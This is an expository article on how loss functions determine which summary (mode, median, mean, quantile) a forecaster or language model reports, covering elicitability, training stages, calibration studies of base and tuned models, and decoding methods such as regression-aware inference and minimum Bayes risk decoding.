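# Which summary of its predictive distribution a fine-tuned language model outputs

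## How a loss function determines which summary a single answer gives

Given the start of a passage, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If someone asks how many people stood in a crowd and the training text doesn't settle the answer, the model will assign some probability to each of several figures, though the user usually sees only one. The model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to a question, given what it has learned.

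A language model's single numerical answer may be the most likely value, the median, the mean or a random draw from its predictive distribution. If the model was trained on human judgements, the answer may instead be the kind that raters like. Which one it is depends on how developers trained the model and how the software picks an answer from the probabilities. The difference matters to anyone who reads the answer as a report of which values the model assigns high probability, or who wonders why a model gives the same reply every time. Statisticians and weather forecasters developed most of the theory for people who must forecast with a single number, and it applies to language models with little change.

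### One crowd and four losses

Suppose a forecaster must report how many people were in a crowd. From what she has read, she gives probability 0.4 to 10 people, 0.35 to 20 and 0.25 to 60. A functional is a rule that turns a whole distribution like this into one summary, such as its mean, its median or its mode (the most probable value). A loss function S(x, y) sets the penalty for reporting x when the true value is y. She does not know y, so she chooses the report with the smallest expected loss, which is the penalty averaged over 10, 20 and 60, weighted by her probabilities.

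Exact-match loss, also called 0-1 loss, is 0 for the right number and 1 for any other. The expected loss of a report is then the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.6 for 10, 0.65 for 20, 0.75 for 60 and 1 for any other number. She should therefore report 10, the mode. The mode minimizes expected loss for any finite list of options, because the most likely option has the smallest chance of being wrong.

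Absolute error, |x − y|, adds one unit of loss for each person she is off. As she raises her report from 10 to 20, each one-person step adds a unit of error if the truth is 10 (probability 0.4) and removes a unit if the truth is 20 or 60 (probability 0.6). The expected loss therefore falls by 0.2 per step, from 16 at 10 to 14 at 20. From 20 to 60, each step adds a unit with probability 0.75 and removes one with probability 0.25, so the expected loss rises by 0.5 per step. The expected loss is lowest at the median, 20, where neither side has more than half of the probability.

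Under squared error, (x − y)², the best report is the mean, m. The expected loss equals E[(Y − m)²] + (x − m)², because deviations from the mean average to zero, which eliminates the cross term. Only (x − m)² depends on the report, and it is zero when x = m. Here m = 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 26, so the forecaster's best report is 26 even though she is certain that the crowd did not number 26.

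Underestimates and overestimates may also lead to different losses. A caterer might lose 0.8 for each guest under-ordered and 0.2 for each guest over-ordered. Raising the report then lowers the expected loss as long as less than 0.8 of the probability lies at or below it, so the best report is the 0.8-quantile. Only 0.75 of the probability lies at or below 20, so the caterer should plan for 60. In general, if the loss per unit is a for an underestimate and b for an overestimate, the best report is the quantile at level a/(a + b), which is the median when a and b are equal.

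| Loss | Expected loss of reporting 10 | of 20 | of 26 | of 60 | Best report | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (0-1) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 10 | mode |
| Absolute error | 16 | 14 | 17 | 34 | 20 | median |
| Squared error | 660 | 440 | 404 | 1,560 | 26 | mean |
| Asymmetric linear (0.8 under, 0.2 over) | 12.8 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 60 | 0.8-quantile |

The forecaster's belief is the same in every row. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) states the relation between the columns in its standard form. A loss S is consistent for a functional T if E_F[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)] for every distribution F in the class under study and every report x. It is strictly consistent if T(F) is the only report that minimizes the expected loss. A functional usually has many consistent losses. Under mild conditions, the consistent losses for the mean are exactly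 those of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) with φ convex. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x².

All of these losses score a single number, whereas log loss scores a stated distribution. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she states her real probabilities, her expected penalty (with natural logarithms) is 1.08. If she exaggerates and states 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it rises to 1.47, and if she claims to be certain of 10, it is infinite. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her whole distribution as she holds it, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, a squared-error score for probabilities, is another. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses the logarithmic score in its main text but treats it as one of several possible training objectives, including the Brier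 score.

Gneiting proves that a consistent loss for a single number also yields a proper scoring rule if one scores a stated distribution by applying the loss to the functional computed from it. But the rule is weak because different distributions can always receive the same score. Someone certain that the crowd numbered 26 and the forecaster with her three-way split would both report a mean of 26. They would receive the same squared-error penalty whatever the truth, and nobody could infer from that number how their distributions differ.

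### Judging a forecast when nobody has named the loss

A request for a "best guess" doesn't specify a loss or a functional. To show what can go wrong, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a normally distributed variable whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the variance and predicted the true mean each day. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 compared with 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error (the size of the miss divided by the forecast).

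The statistician knew the process completely, but she reported the mean, which scores poorly under absolute error because the distribution is skewed and its median is only 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86, better than anyone else. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must either disclose the loss in advance or name the functional and score with a loss that is consistent for it. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which summary forecasters chose as well as how much they know.

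*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for daily maximum temperatures but had no policy on which summary of their beliefs to give or which loss to minimise. A team there chose a loss based on which errors the public seemed to mind. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. It also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. It chose Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

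Under Huber loss, the best answer is a summary that moves from the median towards the mean as the quadratic zone widens. If the zone extends 20 people either side of the reported number, the best answer for the crowd is about 21.3, another number the forecaster knows to be wrong. An answer that looks like a compromise between possibilities may therefore be the correct response to a particular penalty, and calling it evasive or mistaken assumes a different penalty.

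### The mode, and what no loss can draw out

A functional is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. The mean, the median and the other quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. A distribution that puts all its probability on 10 and one that puts it all on 60 both have variance zero. If a loss made zero the best report for each, zero would also be a best report for an even mixture of the two, because the expected loss under that mixture is the average of the two expected losses. But the mixture's variance is 625. The variance can still be obtained indirectly, by eliciting the mean of Y and the mean of Y² and subtracting the square of the first from the second. For the crowd, this gives 1,080 − 26² = 404.

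Among finitely many options, the mode is elicitable because reporting it minimises expected exact-match loss. Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that no other loss function elicits the mode, apart from trivial rescalings and added terms that depend only on the outcome. With two options, suppose wrongly choosing A carries a penalty of c and wrongly choosing B carries a penalty of 2 − c. A is then the best choice whenever its probability is at least c/2. If c is 0.5, A is the best choice from a probability of 0.25 upwards, even though B may be three times as likely. A grader who penalises some mistakes more than others may therefore favour an answer other than the mode.

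For a continuous quantity, every report has probability zero of matching the truth exactly, so the expected exact-match loss is 1 for all reports and favours none. The usual remedy is to set a tolerance ε, with a loss of 0 for reports within ε of the truth and 1 for all others. The best report is then the midpoint of the interval of width 2ε that holds the most probability. Textbooks such as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) obtain the mode by letting the tolerance shrink to zero. But each tolerance defines a different loss, and the limit of the best reports need not be the best report under any single loss.

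In 2010 Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether such a loss existed. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does if the distribution may have any density, using densities with a tall spike that holds almost no probability. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) extends the result to continuous densities with a single peak, so it does not depend on these arguably unrealistic spikes. The argument starts from two nearly flat densities on the same interval, one peaking very slightly at x₁ and the other at x₂. However faint the peaks, the expected value of a strictly consistent loss must be lower for x₁ than for x₂ under the first density, and higher under the second. As both densities flatten towards the uniform density, these requirements force the two expected losses to be equal in the limit. This holds on every interval containing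 both points, and further steps of the same kind cover the remaining cases, so the loss cannot depend on the report.

The indirect method that works for the variance does not work for the mode of a continuous quantity. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2020) proves that no finite set of "identifiable" summaries, a class that includes means, quantiles and nearly every other summary in common use, yields the mode. The method does work when there are only n possible outcomes. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) notes that n − 1 elicited probabilities then determine the whole distribution, and so every summary of it. In the crowd example, the probabilities 0.4 and 0.35 are enough.

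They also tested the tolerance method on a mixture of two bell curves, one with a narrow peak and one with a broad peak. The narrow peak was slightly higher, so it held the true mode. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the broad peak in only 447 of 1,000 trials. Smaller tolerances did slightly worse.

What a scorer can elicit also depends on what the scorer observes. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers a firm with an uncertain belief about the share of patients a drug helps, and a regulator who observes only whether it helped particular patients. Observing one patient is enough to elicit the mean of the firm's belief, but no finite number is enough to elicit its median or mode.

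A language model has a finite set of tokens, so answers of bounded length always include a most probable one. Which answer that is depends on whether different wordings count as the same answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" divide the probability of a single event between them. If a model splits the 0.4 probability of a crowd of 10 evenly between "10" and "ten", the most probable string becomes "20", with 0.35, while the most probable number is still 10.

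### Three stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to give more probability to each token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the expected sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the text, which is log loss with its sign reversed. This objective depends only on which tokens the text contained, not on whether they were true or helpful. An ideally trained model would therefore reproduce the distribution of the text, including its errors and habits of emphasis. The result is a base model, which continues passages and has not been trained as an assistant.

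Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate these example dialogues, as *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes it. The loss applies to the tokens of the answer, given the instruction, so the model minimises it by matching the distribution of the chosen answers. That distribution can differ a good deal from that of the web. For example, if developers left out rambling replies, the model learns to give them little probability. The collections can be large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports fine-tuning on 2.1 million examples, following the recipe of Olmo 3, an openly released model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

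They then used 150,000 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected, for preference optimisation. In this stage, people or other models judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that turns these judgements into a numerical score, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training target as an observed token in pretraining, a curated answer in SFT, and a ranking of candidate answers in preference optimisation. RLHF and DPO both discourage the model from straying far from a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. Wagner and Abend observe that, without this restraint, the model would get the highest reward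 by putting all its probability on the single best-scoring answer, since the reward is given to individual answers and not to the distribution.

Companies vary this scheme. Anthropic says it aligns its Claude models by training them further on documents consistent with its written principles, then using supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in a range of environments. Many developers also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

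### The trained distribution and the answer picked from it

A model's answer depends on the distribution that training produced and on how the software chose one answer from it. Wagner and Abend separate the two by writing a predictor as a learned distribution followed by a decision function, a rule that takes the distribution and returns one output. Suppose a base model has learned exactly the forecaster's probabilities for the crowd. The same training can then lead to different answers. If the software samples, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, the model will output 10 on 40 per cent of occasions, 20 on 35 per cent and 60 on 25 per cent. If the software always takes the most likely option, the model outputs 10 every time. A user who samples many answers and averages them gets about 26.

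The best decision function depends on the loss, as the table above suggests. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) applies the mean, median and mode rules to numbers that a language model generates. A random draw never has a lower expected loss than the best fixed answer under any loss that scores single answers, because its expected loss is an average over the expected losses of the answers it might produce. For the crowd, sampling gives an exact-match loss of 0.655, against 0.6 for always answering 10, and a squared error of 808, against 404 for always answering 26. Sampling has other merits, such as variety.

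A second model, whose training pushed nearly all probability onto 10, gives the same answer as the base model when the software always takes the most likely option. Only repeated sampling separates them, because the base model also outputs 20 and 60 while the second model almost always outputs 10.

Greedy decoding, the usual way of taking the most likely option, chooses the most likely next token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely complete answer. For example, if a model gives "10" a probability of 0.4, "about 20" a probability of 0.35 and "about 60" a probability of 0.25, then the first word is "about" with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore produces "about 20", even though "10" is more likely.

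The training text can also determine which summary a model gives, before any decoding takes place. If a thousand experts all share the forecaster's belief and their employers score them on exact matches, each of them writes "10". A model trained on their answers with log loss, and fitted perfectly, gives "10" a probability of 1, although no expert thought it more than 40 per cent likely. If the employers had used squared error instead, the model would give "26" a probability of 1. More generally, Wagner and Abend point out that ordinary language-model training can make a model concentrate on one answer when the data consist of predictions. Log loss recovers the distribution of what people wrote, which matches the distribution of what they believed only if they wrote answers in proportion to how likely they thought them.

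## A coin toss completed by a base model

A base model given the words "The coin landed on" computes a probability for every possible continuation. Suppose that in its training text, these words are followed by "heads" 75 per cent of the time and "tails" 25 per cent of the time. Pretraining pushes the model to reproduce those percentages instead of putting all the probability on the more common word, because average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

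### Why log loss recovers the whole distribution

Let p(y) be the share of the text in which the opening continues with y, and let q(y) be the probability the model gives to y. The model's expected log loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The two sides are equal because the log p(y) terms on the right cancel. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the continuation is. It doesn't involve q, so no amount of training can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. To see that it cannot be negative, note that log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the continuations that occur in the text gives

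−KL = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0.

The divergence is therefore zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every continuation, so the model with the lowest expected loss matches the whole distribution. For the coin, the entropy is 0.562 (with natural logarithms), which is the expected loss of a model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.75. The expected loss is 0.612 for a model that gives "heads" 0.6 and 1.159 for one that gives it 0.99.

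The result extends from single words to whole answers. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so training token by token also minimises the log loss of the whole answer. But the proof assumes a model flexible enough to match p after every opening and trained on enough text to determine p. Real models don't fully meet these conditions, and they are most likely to miss p after rare openings, because the training loss weights each opening by how often it occurs.

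If the software samples from the ideal model, "heads" comes out three times in four. Each completion is a draw from the distribution, not a summary such as the mean or mode, which would be the same every time. A reader who sees only the completion "tails" can't tell whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.25 or 0.95.

### Three targets for one coin

Now suppose that the coin is bent and lands heads with probability 0.6. Wagner and Abend separate three things that a user might want from the model: how often people write "heads", how often the coin lands heads, and the best single prediction of a toss. The ideal probabilities for "heads" are then 0.75, 0.6 and 1. Each is best by one standard and worse by the others:

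| Probability given to "heads" | Log loss on the text | Log loss on real tosses | Share of tosses that a sampled answer predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (what people write) | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 (what the coin does) | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 (the best prediction) | infinite | infinite | 0.60 |

Of the three models, the one that assigns the coin's true probabilities and samples from them makes the worst predictions, with an expected accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Choosing the likelier side more than 60% of the time would raise its accuracy, but its outputs would no longer match the coin's frequencies.

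A base model is trained to predict what people write. What they write about coin tosses matches how the coin lands only if they saw the tosses and always reported them truthfully. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which language models tend to describe as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

The wording of the prompt can also change the target for the same model. Like the crowd experts who all wrote "10", people who know about the bend should all say "heads" when predicting an unseen toss. A base model that had learned perfectly from such passages would give "heads" a probability near 1 after a request for a prediction and 0.75 after "The coin landed on". Wagner and Abend use this to criticise a 2023 experiment by Hu and Levy, who compared the next-word probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" with those after a question asking which word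 was most likely to come next. Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend argue that it should not, because the question is a request for a prediction, while the bare phrase is text to be continued. Their argument assumes that the people who wrote the text chose the most likely answer when predicting, though they acknowledge that people often add some randomness.

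### The preference for heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several small open models 50 versions of an unfinished sentence about a coin toss. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to sum to 1. Every model was biased towards heads, some of them heavily.

They then added a sentence to the prompt giving the percentage of flips that came up heads. The base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent whatever the stated figure, even when the prompt described the coin as fair. Versions tuned to follow instructions did slightly better, mainly when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads. Size made little difference across a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

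Wagner and Abend attribute the lean to heads appearing more often than tails in the training text. That is plausible, though the coin experiment did not include a count of the two words in that text. Bar-Hillel and colleagues (2014), in *Heads or tails?*, found that about 80 per cent of people asked to imagine a series of tosses also began with heads. They traced this to the word order in the phrase "heads or tails", and could reverse it with small changes to the experiment.

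How to interpret the result depends on what the models are scored against. Gupta and colleagues used the coin's stated bias, but pretraining had rewarded the base models for matching text. Example tosses in the prompt worked much better than a stated percentage. Three tosses brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's real bias, although even 100 did not close the gap entirely. This is probably in part because a model can continue the pattern in a list of outcomes, but a stated percentage helps only if the model has learned how such statements relate to the text that follows.

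Tuned models can judge whether samples fit a stated probability and still fail to produce samples that fit it. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that a tuned Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters was good at judging whether a set of 100 zeros and ones could have come from a stated probability. When the model produced the digits itself, the share of ones differed from the stated probability by 0.25 on average. This average error fell to 0.12 when the prompt gave the probabilities of both digits, not just that of a one. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models to match target distributions can reduce such errors. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the distance between the sampled and intended distributions fell from 0.246 to about 0.1.

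### Wordings and meanings

The proof above concerns strings of text, but users usually care about meaning, and the most likely string can differ from the most likely meaning, as with "10" and "ten" in the crowd example. Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to each of "Heads", "It was heads" and "It came up heads", and 0.4 to "Tails". The most likely string is "Tails", although the total probability of heads is 0.6. Someone who samples many answers and groups them by meaning will find that heads is more common.

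Because each string has one meaning, its log loss splits into two parts:

−log q(string) = −log q(meaning) − log q(string | meaning).

If the model's probabilities match the text, the expected loss in this example is 1.332, of which 0.673 comes from uncertainty about how the coin landed and 0.659 from uncertainty about how the writer will phrase it. An imperfect model might predict phrasing well and meaning badly, particularly in long answers, where most of the tokens depend on phrasing. Low log loss on text therefore doesn't guarantee good probabilities for answers, so researchers have had to measure those separately.

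### How well a base model's probabilities match its accuracy

The usual test is calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, 70 per cent of them are correct. Researchers often summarise calibration with a number called expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by probability, measure the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps.

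A model can do well on this test while knowing very little. Someone who says "heads, 60 per cent" before every toss of the bent coin is perfectly calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on calibration error alone brought that error close to zero but lowered accuracy to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters and compared the letters' probabilities, which avoids the problem of wording because each answer is a single token. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above"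 made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied answers that models gave in their own words. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model when simple text matching was not enough. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no improvement in calibration with model size.

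Their explanation starts from a model that is miscalibrated about meanings. Suppose that on questions where its confidence is c = 0.7, its top answer is right only a = 0.6 of the time. Multiply the probability of every string with the top meaning by a factor e^τ, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average log loss on these questions changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ.

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a = 0.1, so making τ slightly negative lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when the rescaled confidence equals 0.6, where it is about 0.023 lower per question. If c already equals a, no such change lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when adjusting the probability of its top meaning, based only on its confidence, cannot lower its log loss.

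Two further steps connect this theorem to real training. The first is an assumption that pretraining doesn't leave easy reductions in loss unused. The second is an argument that the adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it produces the first word, how its own answers will divide among meanings, because it has to shift the probability of that word accordingly. The paper proves weaker versions of both steps and describes the full mechanism as a conjecture.

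If the conjecture is right, a model should be less well calibrated when it works through a mathematics problem step by step, because it usually can't tell in advance what answer it will reach. Base models were indeed calibrated when they answered mathematics problems at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right, even when it made up a much smaller share of the samples. In a further test, small add-ons were trained to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

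Log loss trains a base model to match its training text, so the model's probabilities are a guide to the truth only on subjects where most of that text is right. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that set, but the prompt listed the correct answer among the options.

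### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version of their model trained with RLHF, and its probabilities were far too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At T = 2.5, a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two options becomes roughly 0.71 to 0.29. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this simple change could not fix.

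OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training also reduced GPT-4's calibration. But the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the RLHF version had not simply forgotten the answers.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned models with their base models on the same free-form answers. The tuned model wrote each answer, and both models then assigned probabilities to its tokens. The table gives their calibration errors on two sets of factual questions.

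| Model that wrote the answer | TriviaQA: tuned model's probabilities | TriviaQA: base model's | Natural Questions: tuned model's | Natural Questions: base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The base model was better in every case, but its errors on Natural Questions were still large. Part of these errors may come from the measure, which averages token probabilities. If four tokens of an answer have probability 1 and the fifth has probability 0.6, the average is 0.92, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.6.

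One explanation for the decline is the training loss. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning don't use a proper scoring rule, so the argument from log loss no longer applies. Supervised fine-tuning does use log loss, so it should do less harm. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while its base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced the average calibration error of Qwen3 models to 0.034, even though they had already been through reinforcement learning. A version given more reinforcement learning had an error of 0.135.

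Tan and colleagues, however, found that every stage of Olmo 2's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, harmed calibration. The results are compatible because log loss favours calibration only on questions like those in the training examples, and only relative to the answers in those examples. The studies also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues counted samples with the same meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged token probabilities.

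Rewards can also worsen calibration directly. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts. An automatic check for correctness avoids that bias but doesn't restore calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left the models overconfident. The paper found that, before this training, confidence varied too little across 64 attempts at each question, so the reward had hardly any well-calibrated attempts to select. The chat format also seems to contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are more confident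 in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Wagner and Abend object to treating all this as damage. They argue that if the aim is accuracy, a model should always give the answer it judges most likely, even if it judges that answer only 60 per cent likely. Its probability of producing the answer should then be close to 1, and this probability is not meant to express its confidence. They are right about what the model should output, but anyone who wants to know its confidence then has to use a base model's probabilities or ask the tuned model how sure it is.

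Some of that information remains in the tuned model's own probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes choosing a temperature for a tuned model by comparing its confidence with that of a pre-trained one, without using any correct answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21 to 7 per cent. Changing the temperature never alters which option ranks first, so much of GPT-4o's error came from how extreme its probabilities were. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that temperature was less effective on a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO, reducing the error only from 0.195 to 0.113. Further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024.

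## A star rating read out as a mode, a median or a mean

Even a well-calibrated model's most likely answer may be a poor report when the answers are numbers, because some wrong numbers are much further from the truth than others. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model guessing how many stars went with the review "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". The model gives 1 star and 3 stars a probability of 0.3 each, and 5 stars a probability of 0.4. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2.

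A rating is one token long, so greedy decoding outputs the most likely rating, 5. That is the best report if only an exact match counts, but a bad one if the size of the error matters. Its expected absolute error is 1.8 stars, against 1.4 for the median, 3, and its expected squared error is 6.0, against 2.76 for the mean, 3.2. Anyone who decodes greedily has therefore chosen exact match as the loss, often without meaning to.

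### Averaging sampled answers

Lukasik and colleagues leave the model as it is and change only how the software picks an answer. Their method, regression-aware inference, has three steps:

1. Sample K answers to the same question at temperature T, and record each answer yᵢ with its probability pᵢ.
2. Give each answer the weight pᵢ^α, where α = T/T′ − 1 and T′ is the temperature the user would like the distribution to have.
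3. Output the weighted mean if the loss is squared error, or the weighted median if it is absolute error.

The weights let the user change the temperature after sampling. Suppose that T is 1. At temperature T′, the probability of an answer would be proportional to p^(1/T′). Sampling already makes answers appear in proportion to p, so the weight has to supply the missing factor, p^(1/T′ − 1), which is p^α. The best report v under squared error then minimises Σ pᵢ^α (yᵢ − v)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ pᵢ^α (yᵢ − v) = 0, and so

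v = Σ pᵢ^α yᵢ / Σ pᵢ^α.

The formula printed in the paper has Σ pⱼ^α yⱼ as its denominator, which would make the answer 1 for every review. This is presumably a misprint, since a constant answer could not have produced the paper's results.

Suppose that 16 samples for the keyboard review contain five 1s, five 3s and six 5s. The unweighted mean is 3.125. With T′ = 1/4, α is 3, so each 1 or 3 has a weight of 0.027 and each 5 has a weight of 0.064. The weighted mean is then 3.76, and the weighted median is 5. Lowering T′ moves both the mean and the median towards the mode.

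The researchers tested the method on 1,500 sentence pairs, which people had scored from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning, and on 1,500 Amazon reviews. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model, with 16 samples per question and T′ = 1/4. The table gives the root mean squared error for similarity and the mean absolute error for reviews.

| PaLM-2 size | Similarity: greedy | Similarity: mean | Reviews: greedy | Reviews: median |
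|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (XXS) | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Small (S) | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Large (L) | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The gains are modest, and smallest for the large model. Lukasik and colleagues link the smaller gain to entropy, which often falls as models grow. On the reviews, entropy fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.36 for the largest. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, the mean, median and mode nearly coincide, so it matters little which one the software reports.

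That explanation fits the similarity scores less well, because the entropy there fell only from 1.14 to 0.98. Much of the shrinkage seems to come from the low value of T′. When the researchers instead used held-out examples to choose the temperature, taking the mean cut the error by 7.6 per cent for the smallest model, 6.4 for the middle one and 8.0 for the largest.

Sampling takes little compute for such short answers. Two samples were enough to beat greedy decoding on similarity, and using more than eight helped little. One can instead compute the probability of every value on a fixed grid, such as 0, 0.5, 1, up to 5. But if a model concentrates its probability around 0.7, a grid like this misses the peak and may give an average near 2.5. With FLAN-T5 XL, another Google model, the grid method had an error of 0.741, worse than greedy decoding at 0.713, while sampling reduced the error to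 0.676.

### The most likely translation

Reporting the mean or median is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding. This rule uses a score u(y, h) for how good an answer h would be if y were the right answer, and chooses the h with the highest expected score when y is drawn from the model's own distribution. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne soon applied it to machine translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, point out that choosing the most likely output is the same rule with a score of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

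The rule also works for answers that can't be averaged. Lukasik and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the hottest month with "May" (probability 0.28), "July" (0.25), "Month of July" (0.24) or "July 2023" (0.23). The mode is "May". But under F1, which measures how many words two answers share, "July" has an expected score of 0.52 and "May" only 0.28, because "July" also gets partial credit for matching a word in the two longer July answers.

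Translation researchers argued about the mode before chatbots were common. Translations often got worse as software searched harder for the most likely one, and Stahlberg and Byrne showed in 2019 that the most likely translation often contained no words. Many researchers blamed the models or their training, but Eikema and Aziz blamed the decision to look for the mode. An empty translation can be the mode even if the model rarely produces it. Suppose that 100,000 good translations share 99.9 per cent of the probability equally, and the empty one has the remaining 0.1 per cent. Sampling from the model almost always gives a good translation, yet the empty one is about 100 times as likely as any one of the good ones.

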